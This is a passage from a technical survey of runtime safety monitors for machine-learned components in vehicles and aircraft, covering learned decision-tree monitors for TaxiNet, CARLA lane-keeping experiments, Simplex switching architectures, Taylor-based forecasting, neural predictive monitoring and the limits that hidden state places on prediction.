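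Torfah and colleagues advise against requiring the classifier to reproduce every label exactly, because simulated data are noisy and there are too many possible windows. In their example, a coarse division of the TaxiNet signals into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain and 8 starting positions gives 3,072 combinations. A skid-mark signal over 10 steps can take 1,024 forms, so there are more than 3 million possible windows. A few hundred runs cover only a small part of them, and the classifier has to generalise to the rest. The TaxiNet team also weighted the two kinds of error so that the tree would tend towards false alarms rather than misses.

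The first monitor will still make errors, especially in situations that were rare in the first batch of runs. Step 8, counterexample-guided refinement, searches for these errors and uses them as new training examples. In a 2021 tutorial, Torfah's team proposed finding both misses and false alarms by simulating the system with and without the monitor. In 2022, Torfah and Seshia made this refinement central to their method in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*. They combined it with conformance testing, which checks how well a monitor agrees with the system's behaviour, and evaluated the method in an autonomous-driving case study.

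In active learning, the training program also chooses which simulations to run next. This usually requires less data, but the program may request a window that nobody knows how to produce. Simulating a run at 3 p.m. under a clear sky is easy, but producing a particular sequence of headings partway through a run is much harder. Torfah and colleagues consider the approach practical when the monitor's signals are fixed at the start of a run or control the simulation directly.

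### Two monitors for TaxiNet

Torfah and colleagues trained their TaxiNet monitors on 500 simulated runs. They used an optimal decision tree algorithm, which searches for the best tree as a whole instead of choosing one question at a time.

The first monitor used a window of a single step and received the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons and far fewer under heavy cloud. An earlier manual analysis had found this weakness, and the tree recovered it without access to the network's training data. But these inputs hardly change during a run, so the monitor in effect decided once whether to use TaxiNet and could not react to anything that happened on the way down the runway.

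Some aircraft with this monitor still left the runway, many of them near the markers 1,000 feet from its start. The researchers found a long band of skid marks over the centreline there. Recording more runs with the same signals would not have solved the problem, because none of those signals changed when the aircraft reached the skid marks.

They therefore trained a second monitor with a 10-step window and skid-mark information as an added input. It raised an alarm after the aircraft had spent 10 steps on the band. A simple controller, standing in for a human pilot, then steered the aircraft back to the centre, and TaxiNet resumed control once the skid marks ended. On a real aircraft, the skid-mark information would need a separate source, such as a map of the runway surface combined with the aircraft's position.

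The evidence for the improvement is a set of example runs. The researchers did not publish miss or false-alarm rates for either monitor, so the study makes a good case for using the procedure to diagnose failures but doesn't show how reliable the finished monitors were. Because the refinement loop can add examples but not signals, people had to make the most important correction by looking at the remaining failures and working out which signal was missing.

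### Lane keeping in CARLA

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues published detailed figures for monitors trained in the CARLA driving simulator. Their car had 15 neural networks for lane keeping. Like TaxiNet, each network used camera images to estimate the car's offset for a steering controller. The specification was that the car must not leave its lane for more than 30 simulation steps. In each situation, the monitor chose the network least likely to cause a violation. If even that network seemed too risky, the monitor switched to a slow, safe fallback.

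The monitor's signals were the weather and time of day (14 combinations), whether the car was at an intersection, and the distance to the car ahead (five classes), which gives 140 possible situations. The monitor used only the current situation, and each training label covered a whole run of 300 steps. It could learn which network suits heavy rain at noon, but it could not use the last few seconds to detect that the car was beginning to drift.

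In each of 1,000 rounds, the training program picked the situation and network for which its predictions were least certain, simulated that pair once, and recorded whether a violation occurred. It retrained the monitor after every 25 rounds.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained each of the 15 networks for one situation. When they averaged the networks' outputs, the car broke the specification in more than half of 500 test runs. Choosing one network for each situation improved the share of safe runs by around 30%, even without the fallback. With the fallback and a false-alarm rate of up to 30%, the share of safe runs reached 80%. The car still broke the specification in the other 20%, even though at least one network had been trained for those conditions.

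The monitor made little difference when all the networks had been trained on every situation. Without the fallback, it did slightly worse than simple averaging at lane keeping, and it did slightly better once the researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of 10% or more. This type of monitor depends on differences between the networks or between the situations in which they work.

The team also compared runs chosen by the training program with runs chosen at random. For lane keeping, a neural-network monitor trained on chosen runs performed almost identically to one trained on an equal amount of random runs. In a harder task with pedestrians and other traffic, which had 700 situations, the monitor trained on random runs relied heavily on the fallback. At one setting, its share of safe runs had just passed that of a simpler monitor trained on chosen runs, but about 47% of its verdicts were false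 alarms, while the simpler monitor had none. So choosing training runs carefully seems to help mainly when there are too many situations for random runs to cover.

### A student replication

Cluitmans's study is a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University. Sebastian Junges, a co-author of the 2021 tutorial, supervised it, so it is not a fully independent test. The study is also simpler than the original work. Cluitmans used Scenic without VerifAI, and the driver he monitored was an ordinary lane-following program with no machine learning. But he published the results of every cycle of the refinement loop, including those in which the monitor got worse.

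In his simulation of a car approaching a parked one, the monitor received five signals: the distances from the moving car's front left and front right corners to the parked car, the rate at which each distance changed, and the steering angle. The window was 5 steps, so each verdict depended on 25 numbers. The horizon was 10 steps, or 1 second. An alarm made the car brake. The loop ran for 50 cycles, with 2,000 new runs in each.

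In the easiest scenario, Cluitmans set up the simulation so that the two cars collided if and only if they were in the same lane, and he gave the monitor a sixth signal that showed whether they were. In the middle scenario, he removed that signal and placed both cars at random in the middle of a lane. In the hardest scenario, the car started behind the parked one at the side of the road and had to steer around it.

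| Scenario | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, final monitor | Runs with an alarm, final monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-lane signal | 27.4% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Random placement | 38.4% | 2.5% | 40.2% |
| Pulling out | 35.5% | 5.4% | 74.1% |

The easiest scenario only confirms that the program works, since a single question about the lane is enough. Random placement is more informative. After about 20 cycles, collisions in the new runs suddenly fell to almost zero, while the share of runs with an alarm stayed roughly constant. The tree had grown by about 70 nodes (questions and verdicts) at around the same time, which probably explains the drop. If braking itself caused no collisions, the table implies that only about 2% to 4% of all runs had an alarm when no collision would have occurred without it.

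When the car was pulling out, that share was about 39% to 44%. In some cycles the monitor raised an alarm in nearly every run, and a monitor that does this keeps the car safe mainly by stopping it from driving. The monitor did better early in the loop, when collisions and alarms were both relatively rare. The final figures may be slightly too favorable, because Cluitmans measured them on the runs he had used to train the first monitor.

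He attributes the failure to overfitting, meaning that the tree adapted to the details of individual training runs instead of learning a general pattern. The task encourages overfitting because a safe manoeuvre and a collision begin in much the same way. A car leaving a parking space first points almost straight at the car in front and then steers away. To tell safe runs from collisions, the tree has to combine distance, closing speed and steering angle, but each of its tests uses only one of these values. It therefore needs many tests, and each further test applies to fewer training examples. The tree grew from 213 nodes to 415 over the 50 cycles. An alarm at any point also counts against the whole run, so even a small error rate per window can affect a large share of runs.

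The refinement loop may have made things worse. Cluitmans could not simulate the same run with and without the monitor, because braking changed the random numbers that the simulator drew afterwards. He therefore could not tell whether a collision would have followed an alarm if the monitor had not braked. If the loop ignores such cases, it corrects misses but not false alarms, and the tree gradually becomes too sensitive. If it treats every alarm without a collision as false, it labels dangerous windows safe whenever the brakes worked. Neither problem alone explains the failure, since the same loop did well with random placement. Recording alarms without acting on them would let each run continue to its natural end and give every window a valid label.

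### Training on degraded pictures

All of these monitors depend on a simulator of the whole vehicle's behaviour. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components*, start from existing data sets instead. They degrade the data and use machine learning to train a monitor that predicts the safety risk of the machine-learning component's output. Their initial experiments on public data sets of speed-sign images showed that the approach can work.

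Unlike a measure of unfamiliarity, the monitor can learn which kinds of image damage cause the network to make errors. If a network reads speed signs well in dim light but badly through blur, a monitor trained on the network's results can accept the dark picture and reject the blurred one. This addresses the objection that Guérin's team raised against out-of-distribution detectors. Training examples are also easy to produce, because one labelled picture can yield many degraded versions whose correct answer is still known.

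This approach has two limits compared with full simulation. The monitor is trained only on the kinds of damage its designers thought of, so TaxiNet's designers would have had to think of the aircraft's shadow. A data set of separate pictures also doesn't record what the vehicle did next, so somebody has to decide how much risk each error carries. Misreading a 30 sign as an 80, for example, may be harmless in a traffic jam but dangerous outside a school. In a simulation of the whole vehicle, the risk can be judged from what happens in the run.

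### Readable trees or stronger classifiers

Torfah and colleagues argue that a monitor must be more trustworthy than the system it watches, and that people or verification tools should be able to inspect it. A small decision tree meets this requirement. Engineers could compare the first TaxiNet tree with what they already knew about clear afternoons, and a regulator could do the same. Anyone reading the tree could also see that it didn't check the runway surface.

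Decision trees become less easy to interpret as the task gets harder. Cluitmans praises them for being easy to interpret, but his trees for the two harder scenarios were too large to print legibly in the thesis. An engineer can follow the tests that led to one alarm, but cannot easily tell whether a tree with 415 nodes is sensible as a whole. Torfah's team accepts that a monitor with more inputs can be more accurate but is harder to understand. Limiting the depth of the tree keeps it readable but causes more errors.

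Better signals can sometimes avoid the trade-off. Suppose the monitor should raise an alarm when a collision is less than 10 steps away. A car approaching at 1 metre per step needs an alarm at 10 metres, and one approaching at half a metre per step needs it at 5. A tree that receives distance and speed separately has to approximate this relationship with many thresholds on each. If the designers divide distance by closing speed beforehand, a single threshold is enough. The car pulling out of a parking space would also need a signal that accounts for its steering, which is harder to define.

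Another option is a classifier that combines signals by itself. Logistic regression, which Luque-Cerpa and colleagues use, multiplies each signal s by a learned weight w, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

This formula can weigh distance against speed directly, and people can still inspect the weights. It also did better than a neural network monitor trained on the same number of runs in the experiments with specialised lane-keeping networks. The researchers suspect the neural network monitor needed more data. Both were fast enough, with logistic regression taking about 5 microseconds per decision and the neural network about 205.

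The result leaves open which classifier is best, because those monitors had only a few simple signals and 1,000 training runs. Cluitmans had 25 numbers per window and up to 100,000 runs, so a stronger classifier might well have beaten his tree. He suggests random forests, which combine many trees, and neural networks, but tested neither. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) moves further from the readable tree by forecasting a safety measure over time from the operating conditions and the component's outputs. It is aimed at companies that assemble vehicles from components made by others.

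Designers can examine a monitor's failures even if nobody can understand how it works. Torfah and colleagues propose running VerifAI's search on the complete system, including the monitor, to look for scenes in which the monitor gives the wrong verdict. Engineers can replay and study each scene, but a search that finds none does not prove that the monitor is always right.

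## How early must the warning come, and how far ahead can a monitor predict?

A correct alarm helps only if the fallback still has time to act. The total time needed is the sum of the delay while the monitor collects enough readings to decide, the time to switch control, and the duration of the manoeuvre.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) whose fallback is to brake at 5 m/s² takes v/a = 4 seconds and v²/2a = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor needs half a second of readings and the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the alarm, the car travels another 14 metres before it starts to slow, so it needs 4.7 seconds and 54 metres in total. At 10 readings per second, 4.7 seconds is 47 time steps.

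The hazard determines whether the prediction horizon must also be 47 steps. If a cloudburst is about to blind the camera wherever the car is, the car should be standing still when the rain arrives, so the monitor needs all 47 steps. If the hazard is a parked car, which stays in one place, the alarm only has to come when the moving car is 54 metres away. At a constant 20 metres per second, the moving car would cover that distance in 2.7 seconds, so a horizon of 27 steps is enough. A monitor with a 47-step horizon would raise its alarm 94 metres away, making the car brake for some obstacles it was going to steer around.

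Short horizons only suit low speeds. Cluitmans used a horizon of one second. With the brakes in this example, one second is enough to stop before hitting a parked car at up to 10 metres per second if braking starts immediately, but only at up to 3 metres per second if it starts 0.7 seconds late. The monitor's design can add to the delay. The second TaxiNet monitor raised its alarm after 10 steps on the skid marks, which left the fallback 10 fewer steps in which to act. A human fallback usually takes longer to respond than a brake, so some rules for automated cars set a minimum handover time.

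### Can the fallback still cope?

A monitor can time its warning by tracking what the fallback can still do instead of predicting how the learned component will behave. Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the Simplex architecture, which is based on this idea. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one, and a decision module switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

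Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast program that may contain errors sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. Steering commands are harder to check because there may be no way to tell at runtime whether a command is correct. Sha therefore allows a command as long as the simple controller could still stabilise the system afterwards. He cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits of a secondary controller based on the much older Boeing 747.

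*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* defines the switching condition more precisely. That paper (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all safety constraints and operating limits. The recoverable states are a set R of admissible states from which the fallback can keep the system inside R forever. The decision module may leave the advanced controller in charge only if the next state will still be in R:

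f(x, u, w) ∈ R for every possible disturbance w,

where x is the present state, u the proposed command, and f the rule that gives the next state.

For the car and the parked obstacle, a state is recoverable if the remaining distance is at least 0.7v + v²/10 metres, where v is the speed in metres per second. At 20 metres per second, that is 54 metres. If the module checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the module should switch at 56 metres. A module that checked only whether the next state is collision-free would switch far too late, because the car would still pass that check 20 metres from the obstacle, when it could no longer stop.

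This condition also defines a late alarm exactly, as one that comes after the system has left R. Checking the condition requires no forecast of the learned component beyond its next command, which is a great advantage when that component is a black box. The long prediction is of the fallback, which is simple enough to analyse. But the decision module needs the system's actual state and a model of its motion, and TaxiNet's aircraft has no reliable measurement of its true offset. Switching at the edge of R also leaves the fallback no margin, so the car in the example must brake at its full 5 m/s².

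Finding R is the difficult part. For linear systems with linear constraints, engineers can use standard methods to compute the fallback and the switching rule together. For nonlinear systems, *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) uses a barrier certificate to find a recoverable region. The certificate is a function h of the state that proves safety. If h starts at or above zero, it cannot drop below zero as long as the fallback is in control.

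If the monitor's safe region is smaller than necessary, the system stays safe, but the monitor switches away from the advanced controller, which performs better, too often. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives switching rules that keep the advanced controller active as much of the time as possible while preserving the proof that the whole system is correct.

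### Checking the fallback's plan at runtime

Many useful fallbacks are too complex to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought. One requires verifying the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic before deployment. The other allows an unverified fallback, whose trajectory is computed while the system runs.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second approach. Their decision module always stores a plan that it has already found to be safe. At each time step the system does the following:

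1. The advanced controller outputs one command.
2. The fallback controller adds further commands to it, producing a complete plan that begins with the advanced controller's command and then brings the system to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If disturbances are possible, it computes all the states that the system might reach.
4. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored plan. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old one.
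5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan.

The plan has to be safe permanently, so it must end in a state the system can maintain, such as a car stopped at the roadside, a drone on the ground, or aircraft flying in circles that do not cross. For the car in the example, the check has to cover all 4.7 seconds until the car stops, because another vehicle could enter its path while it brakes.

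Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the decision module accepts only permanently safe ones. This holds because the module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, and what remains of a safe plan after one step is still safe. A module that rejected every new plan would also meet this requirement, so they also prove transparency, which means that the advanced controller stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves a way to safety and both the fallback and the decision module work optimally.

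Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16s that started on a circle and flew towards its centre. The fallback used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep them at least 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but turned the aircraft so far off course that they stayed 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex intervened less and let them pass 1,600 feet apart.

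With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet. That left almost no margin, so the aircraft could have broken the limit if the model of their motion had been slightly inaccurate. Computing time is also a concern. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so simulating a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, while the system chose new commands every 2 seconds. A slow check leaves the aircraft on old plans, though it doesn't make the system unsafe. The check took only about 2 milliseconds for seven ground robots with simpler dynamics, even with disturbances.

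More recent work builds on both schools. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes deciding when to switch by using reachability computations that fit within the available computing time. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check that each command leaves the vehicle able to finish its task, with its checkpoints still reachable and enough of its budget left. Collision checks alone don't ensure this, because a car that stops safely whenever there is doubt may pass them all without ever reaching its destination.

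### Handing control back

After an alarm, the system must eventually decide when the advanced controller may resume. If it uses the same limit for switching to the fallback and for switching back, control can toggle rapidly, because the fallback moves the car just inside the limit and the advanced controller then takes it out again.

The usual remedy is a stricter condition for switching back. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) returns control only if another alarm is unlikely in the next m steps. With h as the barrier function, ḣ its rate of change and η the length of a time step, the main condition is

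h(x) ≥ m · η · |ḣ(x)|.

Suppose h measures the car's spare stopping distance and is changing by 5 metres per second. With steps of 0.1 seconds and m = 10, the car needs at least 5 metres to spare before the advanced controller resumes. The rule is a heuristic because h may start to change faster. A version based on the fastest possible change would guarantee m steps without an alarm, but could keep the fallback in control longer than necessary.

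*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses a fixed ratio instead. It chooses among several fallback controllers, each with a safe region in which a function V of the state is at most c. Control returns only when V has fallen to αc, where α is between 0 and 1. A third option, used in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), is to require a minimum dwell time under the fallback, because switching too quickly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if it is stable under each one alone.

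When the switching condition is proven, toggling between the learned component and the fallback mainly reduces comfort and progress, because the state stays recoverable however often control changes. A monitor learned from recorded runs has no such guarantee. It may also have to make predictions in situations that its training data did not contain, because after a fallback manoeuvre the learned component can resume from positions it would never have reached by itself.

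*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) uses a weighted average of the two controllers' commands, which can make the transition between them smoother. But the average of two safe commands isn't always safe. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the average may lead straight into it.

### Forecasting the motion

Simplex needs a model of the system. Without one, a monitor can measure how the system is moving and extrapolate. The simplest version, time-to-collision, divides the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and assumes that this speed stays constant.

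A time-to-collision estimate that assumes a constant closing speed is too long when the car in front is braking. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, 30 metres apart, and the one in front starts braking at 5 m/s². One second later the gap is 27.5 metres. From the last two readings, taken 0.1 seconds apart, a monitor calculates a closing speed of 4.75 m/s and a time-to-collision of 5.8 seconds. But if the front car keeps braking at the same rate and the rear car doesn't slow down, they will collide in just under 2.5 seconds.

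Taylor-based Predictive Monitoring, the method that Henzinger and colleagues developed, also accounts for acceleration and, if desired, for higher derivatives. It estimates them by taking differences between past readings x₀, x₋₁, x₋₂ and so on, at intervals of τ:

∇x₀ = (x₀ − x₋₁)/τ, ∇²x₀ = (∇x₀ − ∇x₋₁)/τ, …

It then puts these estimates into a Taylor polynomial of degree l to predict the state m steps ahead:

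x̂ₘ = x₀ + ∇x₀ · (mτ) + ∇²x₀/2! · (mτ)² + … + ∇ˡx₀/l! · (mτ)ˡ.

The monitor does this separately for each number that describes the state, and raises an alarm if any predicted state within the horizon breaks the specification. With l = 1 the method reduces to time-to-collision. With l = 2, three readings from the two-car example give an acceleration of −5 m/s² and a predicted collision in 2.5 seconds, which is nearly exact.

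Henzinger and colleagues compared the method with time-to-collision in two simulations, one of an F-16 that had to stay between 1,000 and 45,000 feet, and one of a one-tenth-scale racing car that had to keep at least half a metre from the edge of the track. The car had 70 controllers. Of these, 54 followed a planned path and drove smoothly, while 16 steered towards the largest gap and drove more jerkily. The following results for the car show the share of unsafe time steps that a warning preceded and the share of safe steps that counted as false alarms.

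| Controllers | Horizon | Warned, Taylor | Warned, time-to-collision | False alarms, Taylor | False alarms, time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.5 s | 99.9% | 95.4% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Planned path | 1 s | 99.1% | 87.0% | 9.9% | 23.6% |
| Largest gap | 0.5 s | 99.3% | 80.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Largest gap | 1 s | 99.7% | 91.1% | 26.2% | 19.8% |

The Taylor method was clearly better on smooth paths. With the jerky controllers, it missed fewer violations but raised more false alarms. For the F-16, both methods warned of every violation, but the Taylor method raised fewer false alarms.

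Even for long horizons, the method made each prediction in about 2 milliseconds on a personal computer, well within the 10 milliseconds between the racing car's readings.

### Why forecasts get worse with distance

Doubling the horizon from 0.5 seconds to 1 second multiplied the Taylor method's false alarms by about 5 with the jerky controllers and 7 with the smooth ones. The mathematics explains why errors grow so fast. If the motion is smooth enough to have l + 1 continuous derivatives, and the last of these never exceeds B in size, the error from leaving out the higher terms is at most

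B/(l + 1)! · (mτ)ˡ⁺¹.

For l = 2, B limits how quickly the acceleration can change. With B = 1 m/s³, a gentle change, the error can reach 2 centimetres after half a second and 17 centimetres after one second. After the 2.7 seconds that the braking car needed for a parked obstacle, it can reach 3.3 metres, and after 4.7 seconds about 17 metres. Small errors in the estimated derivatives also have a larger effect as the horizon grows.

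Using more derivatives doesn't always help. Degree 2 worked best for the racing car and degree 3 for the F-16. For the jerky controllers, degree 1 was slightly better for forecasts beyond 0.8 seconds.

Sensor noise makes high degrees even riskier. If each position reading can be off by 1 centimetre and the readings are 0.01 seconds apart, the estimated acceleration can be off by up to 400 m/s². Taking readings 0.1 seconds apart reduces this to 4 m/s², but the monitor then responds more slowly and estimates derivatives less accurately when the motion changes. Real monitors would need to smooth their readings first, which adds delay. Henzinger and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and left numerical instability for later study.

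The error bound also requires a value for B, which a true black box does not provide. The monitor can run without it, but then its forecasts have no guarantee.

A more basic limit is that extrapolating a smooth curve cannot predict a sudden event. A car's earlier motion gives no sign that a child is about to run into the road. Similarly, if an aircraft using TaxiNet follows the centreline perfectly until it reaches a band of skid marks, extrapolation will forecast perfect tracking until the aircraft starts to drift. A monitor with a map of the skid marks could raise an alarm earlier because it has information about the cause. However, extrapolation can detect a drift whose cause nobody thought of, as long as the drift is slow enough for the fallback to correct.

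### Networks that imitate a reachability check

A reachability check considers every path that a model allows, not just a single forecast, and tests whether any of them leads from the present state to an unsafe state within the time horizon. The model can be a hybrid system, which combines smooth motion with jumps between modes, such as a change of gear, so it can include some sudden events that a Taylor polynomial misses.

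These checks are usually too slow to run on board. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, describe an alternative called neural predictive monitoring. The designers run the check in advance on many sampled states, label each one safe or unsafe, and train a neural network to predict the label. If a check cannot reach a definite answer, they treat the state as unsafe. Only the network runs on board.

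The TaxiNet procedure labeled a window safe if the recorded run continued safely. Here, a state is labeled unsafe if even one possible continuation is unsafe, whether or not it occurred in a simulation.

In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018), Phan, Paoletti and colleagues tested an early version on six models, including a quadcopter, a cruise controller and a helicopter. They used small networks with three hidden layers of 10 neurons, trained on 20,000 states. Classifying a state took about 1 millisecond. On four of the models, the networks classified at least 99.8% of new states correctly. The helicopter and a car powertrain were harder, and their networks needed a million training states to reach 99.9% and 99.3%.

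Decision trees did almost as well as neural networks on the four easier models, with accuracies above 99%. On the helicopter model, they reached only 80%, while neural networks trained on the same number of states reached 98%. Trees seem to be less accurate when a verdict depends on many variables at once.

A monitor with high accuracy can still miss a significant number of unsafe states. For the powertrain, the network classified 0.33% of all tested states as safe when they were unsafe. If only 1 state in 20 were unsafe, the network would have missed nearly 7% of the unsafe states. Phan and colleagues reduced such errors by searching for states that the network wrongly accepted and retraining it on them. On three models, this almost eliminated the errors within 5 to 10 rounds but slightly increased false alarms. On the powertrain, 150 rounds reduced the rate to 0.15%. A similar retraining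 loop went wrong for Cluitmans's car leaving a parking space, where labelling involved guessing what would have happened if the car had not braked, whereas Phan's team could check the correct label of any state directly.

When the motion is partly random, Cairoli and colleagues simulate many continuations from each state and compute the robustness of each, meaning how far it stays from a violation. The network then learns to predict a low quantile of these values, such as the value that 95% of the continuations exceed. The monitor can raise an alarm when this quantile falls below zero. Over a longer horizon, the continuations usually spread further apart, which lowers the quantile and causes more alarms. Designers can use the width of the spread to see how much certainty they lose with each additional second.

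The approach depends on the accuracy of the model used to produce the labels. If the model leaves out pedestrians, so does the check, and a network that reproduces the check perfectly will miss every accident with a pedestrian. Cairoli and colleagues add statistical bounds on the network's errors, but these measure how well the network matches the check, not how accurate the model is. Phan's networks also received the complete state of the model, including every position and speed, whereas a vehicle usually has only partial and noisy measurements.

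## What can no monitor tell from its observations?

A vehicle's sensors don't measure its full state, and sometimes the unmeasured part determines whether a violation follows. Suppose a car has to stay in its lane, and its monitor receives only the speed and the air temperature. Every reading in the observation window is 20 metres per second and 1 °C. The road may be icy, but the car has no sensor that measures ice. In 1,000 recorded runs with exactly these readings, 30 cars slide out of their lane within the prediction horizon.

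Suppose a monitor receives the same window of readings in 1,000 runs, and the car slides in 30 of them. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same window, it will either miss all 30 slides or raise 970 false alarms. A larger neural network doesn't change this, because the inputs are identical. More runs would improve the estimate of how often cars with these readings slide, but they wouldn't show whether the next one will. With 1,000 runs, an engineer can estimate the rate at 3%, give or take about half a percentage point. With 100,000 runs, the margin shrinks to about a twentieth of a point.

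### The smallest achievable error

If a share p of identical windows ends in a violation, no monitor can have an error rate below

min(p, 1 − p),

which is 0.03 for the car. Random verdicts do not beat this limit. A monitor that raises an alarm with probability q has an average error rate of p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which always lies between p and 1 − p. To get the limit for all windows together, one weights each group by how often it occurs:

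E = Σ P(w) · min(p(w), 1 − p(w)), summed over all distinct windows w.

Only information that splits a group can lower its limit. Suppose a road-surface sensor shows that 50 of the 1,000 cars were on ice, and that 28 of those slid, along with 2 of the other 950. An alarm on ice then causes 22 false alarms and 2 misses, so the total falls from 30 errors to 24. A longer history could also lower the total if it showed that rain fell in the evening and the temperature then dropped below zero. But if the ice formed before the car was switched on, a longer history from the car's own sensors would not include that evening's weather.

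The total number of errors can understate how useful a sensor is. If 100 cars had been on ice and the same 28 had slid, the smallest total would still be 30, because most cars stay in their lane even on ice. Yet the sensor would be very useful, because an alarm only on ice would come before 28 of the 30 slides and cause 72 false alarms instead of 970. Whether an alarm on ice is better than silence depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the formula counts them equally.

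Torfah and colleagues list three ways to reduce a monitor's errors: more simulation data, a greater variety of signals, and a more expressive type of monitor. More data improves poor estimates, and a more expressive monitor can separate windows that a small decision tree treats as the same, such as 1 °C and 4 °C. Only a greater variety of signals reduces the errors that no monitor could avoid with the existing signals. It is hard to tell which remedy a monitor needs, because real readings have many decimals and two windows are almost never identical. With a simulator, the designers can train a second monitor that also receives the hidden variables. If it makes far fewer errors, the first monitor lacks a signal.

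### What the strict definition demands

Under the strict definition, the 30 slides put the car's history outside the safe operating region, so a monitor that follows that definition must raise an alarm on all 1,000 windows.

The region need not be empty, though. At 5 metres per second the car may hold its lane even on ice, and the same temperature reading would then be inside the region at that lower speed. A fallback that slows the car can bring it back inside the region without anyone finding out whether there was ice.

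The drawback is slow driving on every cold morning. Torfah and colleagues say that monitors that never miss a violation are generally too conservative, and warn that people tend to ignore a monitor that raises many alarms. For TaxiNet, they therefore weighted the errors instead of ruling out misses.

### Conflicting labels in the training data

The same 1,000 windows cause trouble in training, because 970 copies are labelled "safe" and 30 "unsafe". Under the strict definition, every copy is labelled unsafe if any one of them is. The monitor then becomes more cautious as its designers run more simulations. If a window leads to a violation once in 1,000 times, the chance that at least one copy is unsafe is about 10% with 100 copies and over 99% with 5,000. A single glitch in the simulator can also flip the label of a whole group, and Torfah and colleagues accept that monitors trained on such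 labels are very conservative and cope badly with noise.

As an alternative they suggest averaging the robustness of the copies. If the 970 safe cars stayed half a metre inside the lane and the other 30 went 1 metre beyond it, the average is

(970 × 0.5 − 30 × 1) / 1,000 ≈ 0.46 metres,

so the whole group counts as safe and the 30 slides disappear from the data. A low quantile preserves them only if it is low enough. The margin that 99% of the runs exceed or equal would be −1 metre here, but the margin for 95% would be half a metre.

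Designers can also leave the conflicting labels in place and let the training program weigh them. If a miss counts w times as much as a false alarm, the program assigns this group an alarm when 30w is greater than 970, so w must be at least 33. The monitor can instead report the 3% itself, which keeps all the available information about the group and lets someone set the alarm threshold later.

### When an event can be foretold with certainty

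In some systems a monitor can predict an event with no misses or false alarms, even though part of the state is hidden. Genc and Lafortune (2009) defined this property, called predictability, for discrete-event systems, which move between distinct states when events occur. The monitor observes only some of these events.

Write f for the event to predict and obs(s) for the part of a run s that the monitor receives. The event f is predictable if there is a number n such that every run ending in f has an earlier stage t, before f, with this property:

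for every run u that does not contain f and has obs(u) = obs(t), every continuation of u by n or more events contains f.

Before each occurrence of f, there must be a moment when f is unavoidable in every run that fits the observations. The number n limits how long after that moment f can occur.

An onboard computer with a cooling fan can serve as an example. The event to predict is the shutdown.

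| State | Event | Next state | Does the monitor receive the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal | normal temperature reading | 1 | yes |
| 1. Normal | fan stops | 2 | no |
| 2. Fan stopped | high temperature reading | 3 | yes |
| 3. Overheating | shutdown | 4 | yes |
| 4. Off | "no reading" signal | 4 | yes |

The shutdown is predictable here. After a high reading the computer can only be in state 3, and the next event from there is always the shutdown, so n = 1 is enough.

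The shutdown is no longer predictable if we add a fifth state, in which the fan works but the sun has warmed the computer. A high reading leads from state 1 to state 5, and a normal reading leads back to state 1. After a high reading, the computer may therefore be in state 3 or in state 5, and from state 5 it can return to normal and run forever. The monitor receives nothing else between the high reading and the shutdown, so it cannot determine in advance that a shutdown is certain. An alarm at every high reading would still precede every shutdown, but it would also give false alarms when the sun warms the computer.

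The remedies are the same as for the icy road. With a sensor on the fan, the monitor would detect the event "fan stops" and could again predict the shutdown, one event earlier than before. A longer history would also work if an overheating computer always gave two high readings before shutting down, because the sun causes only one at a time.

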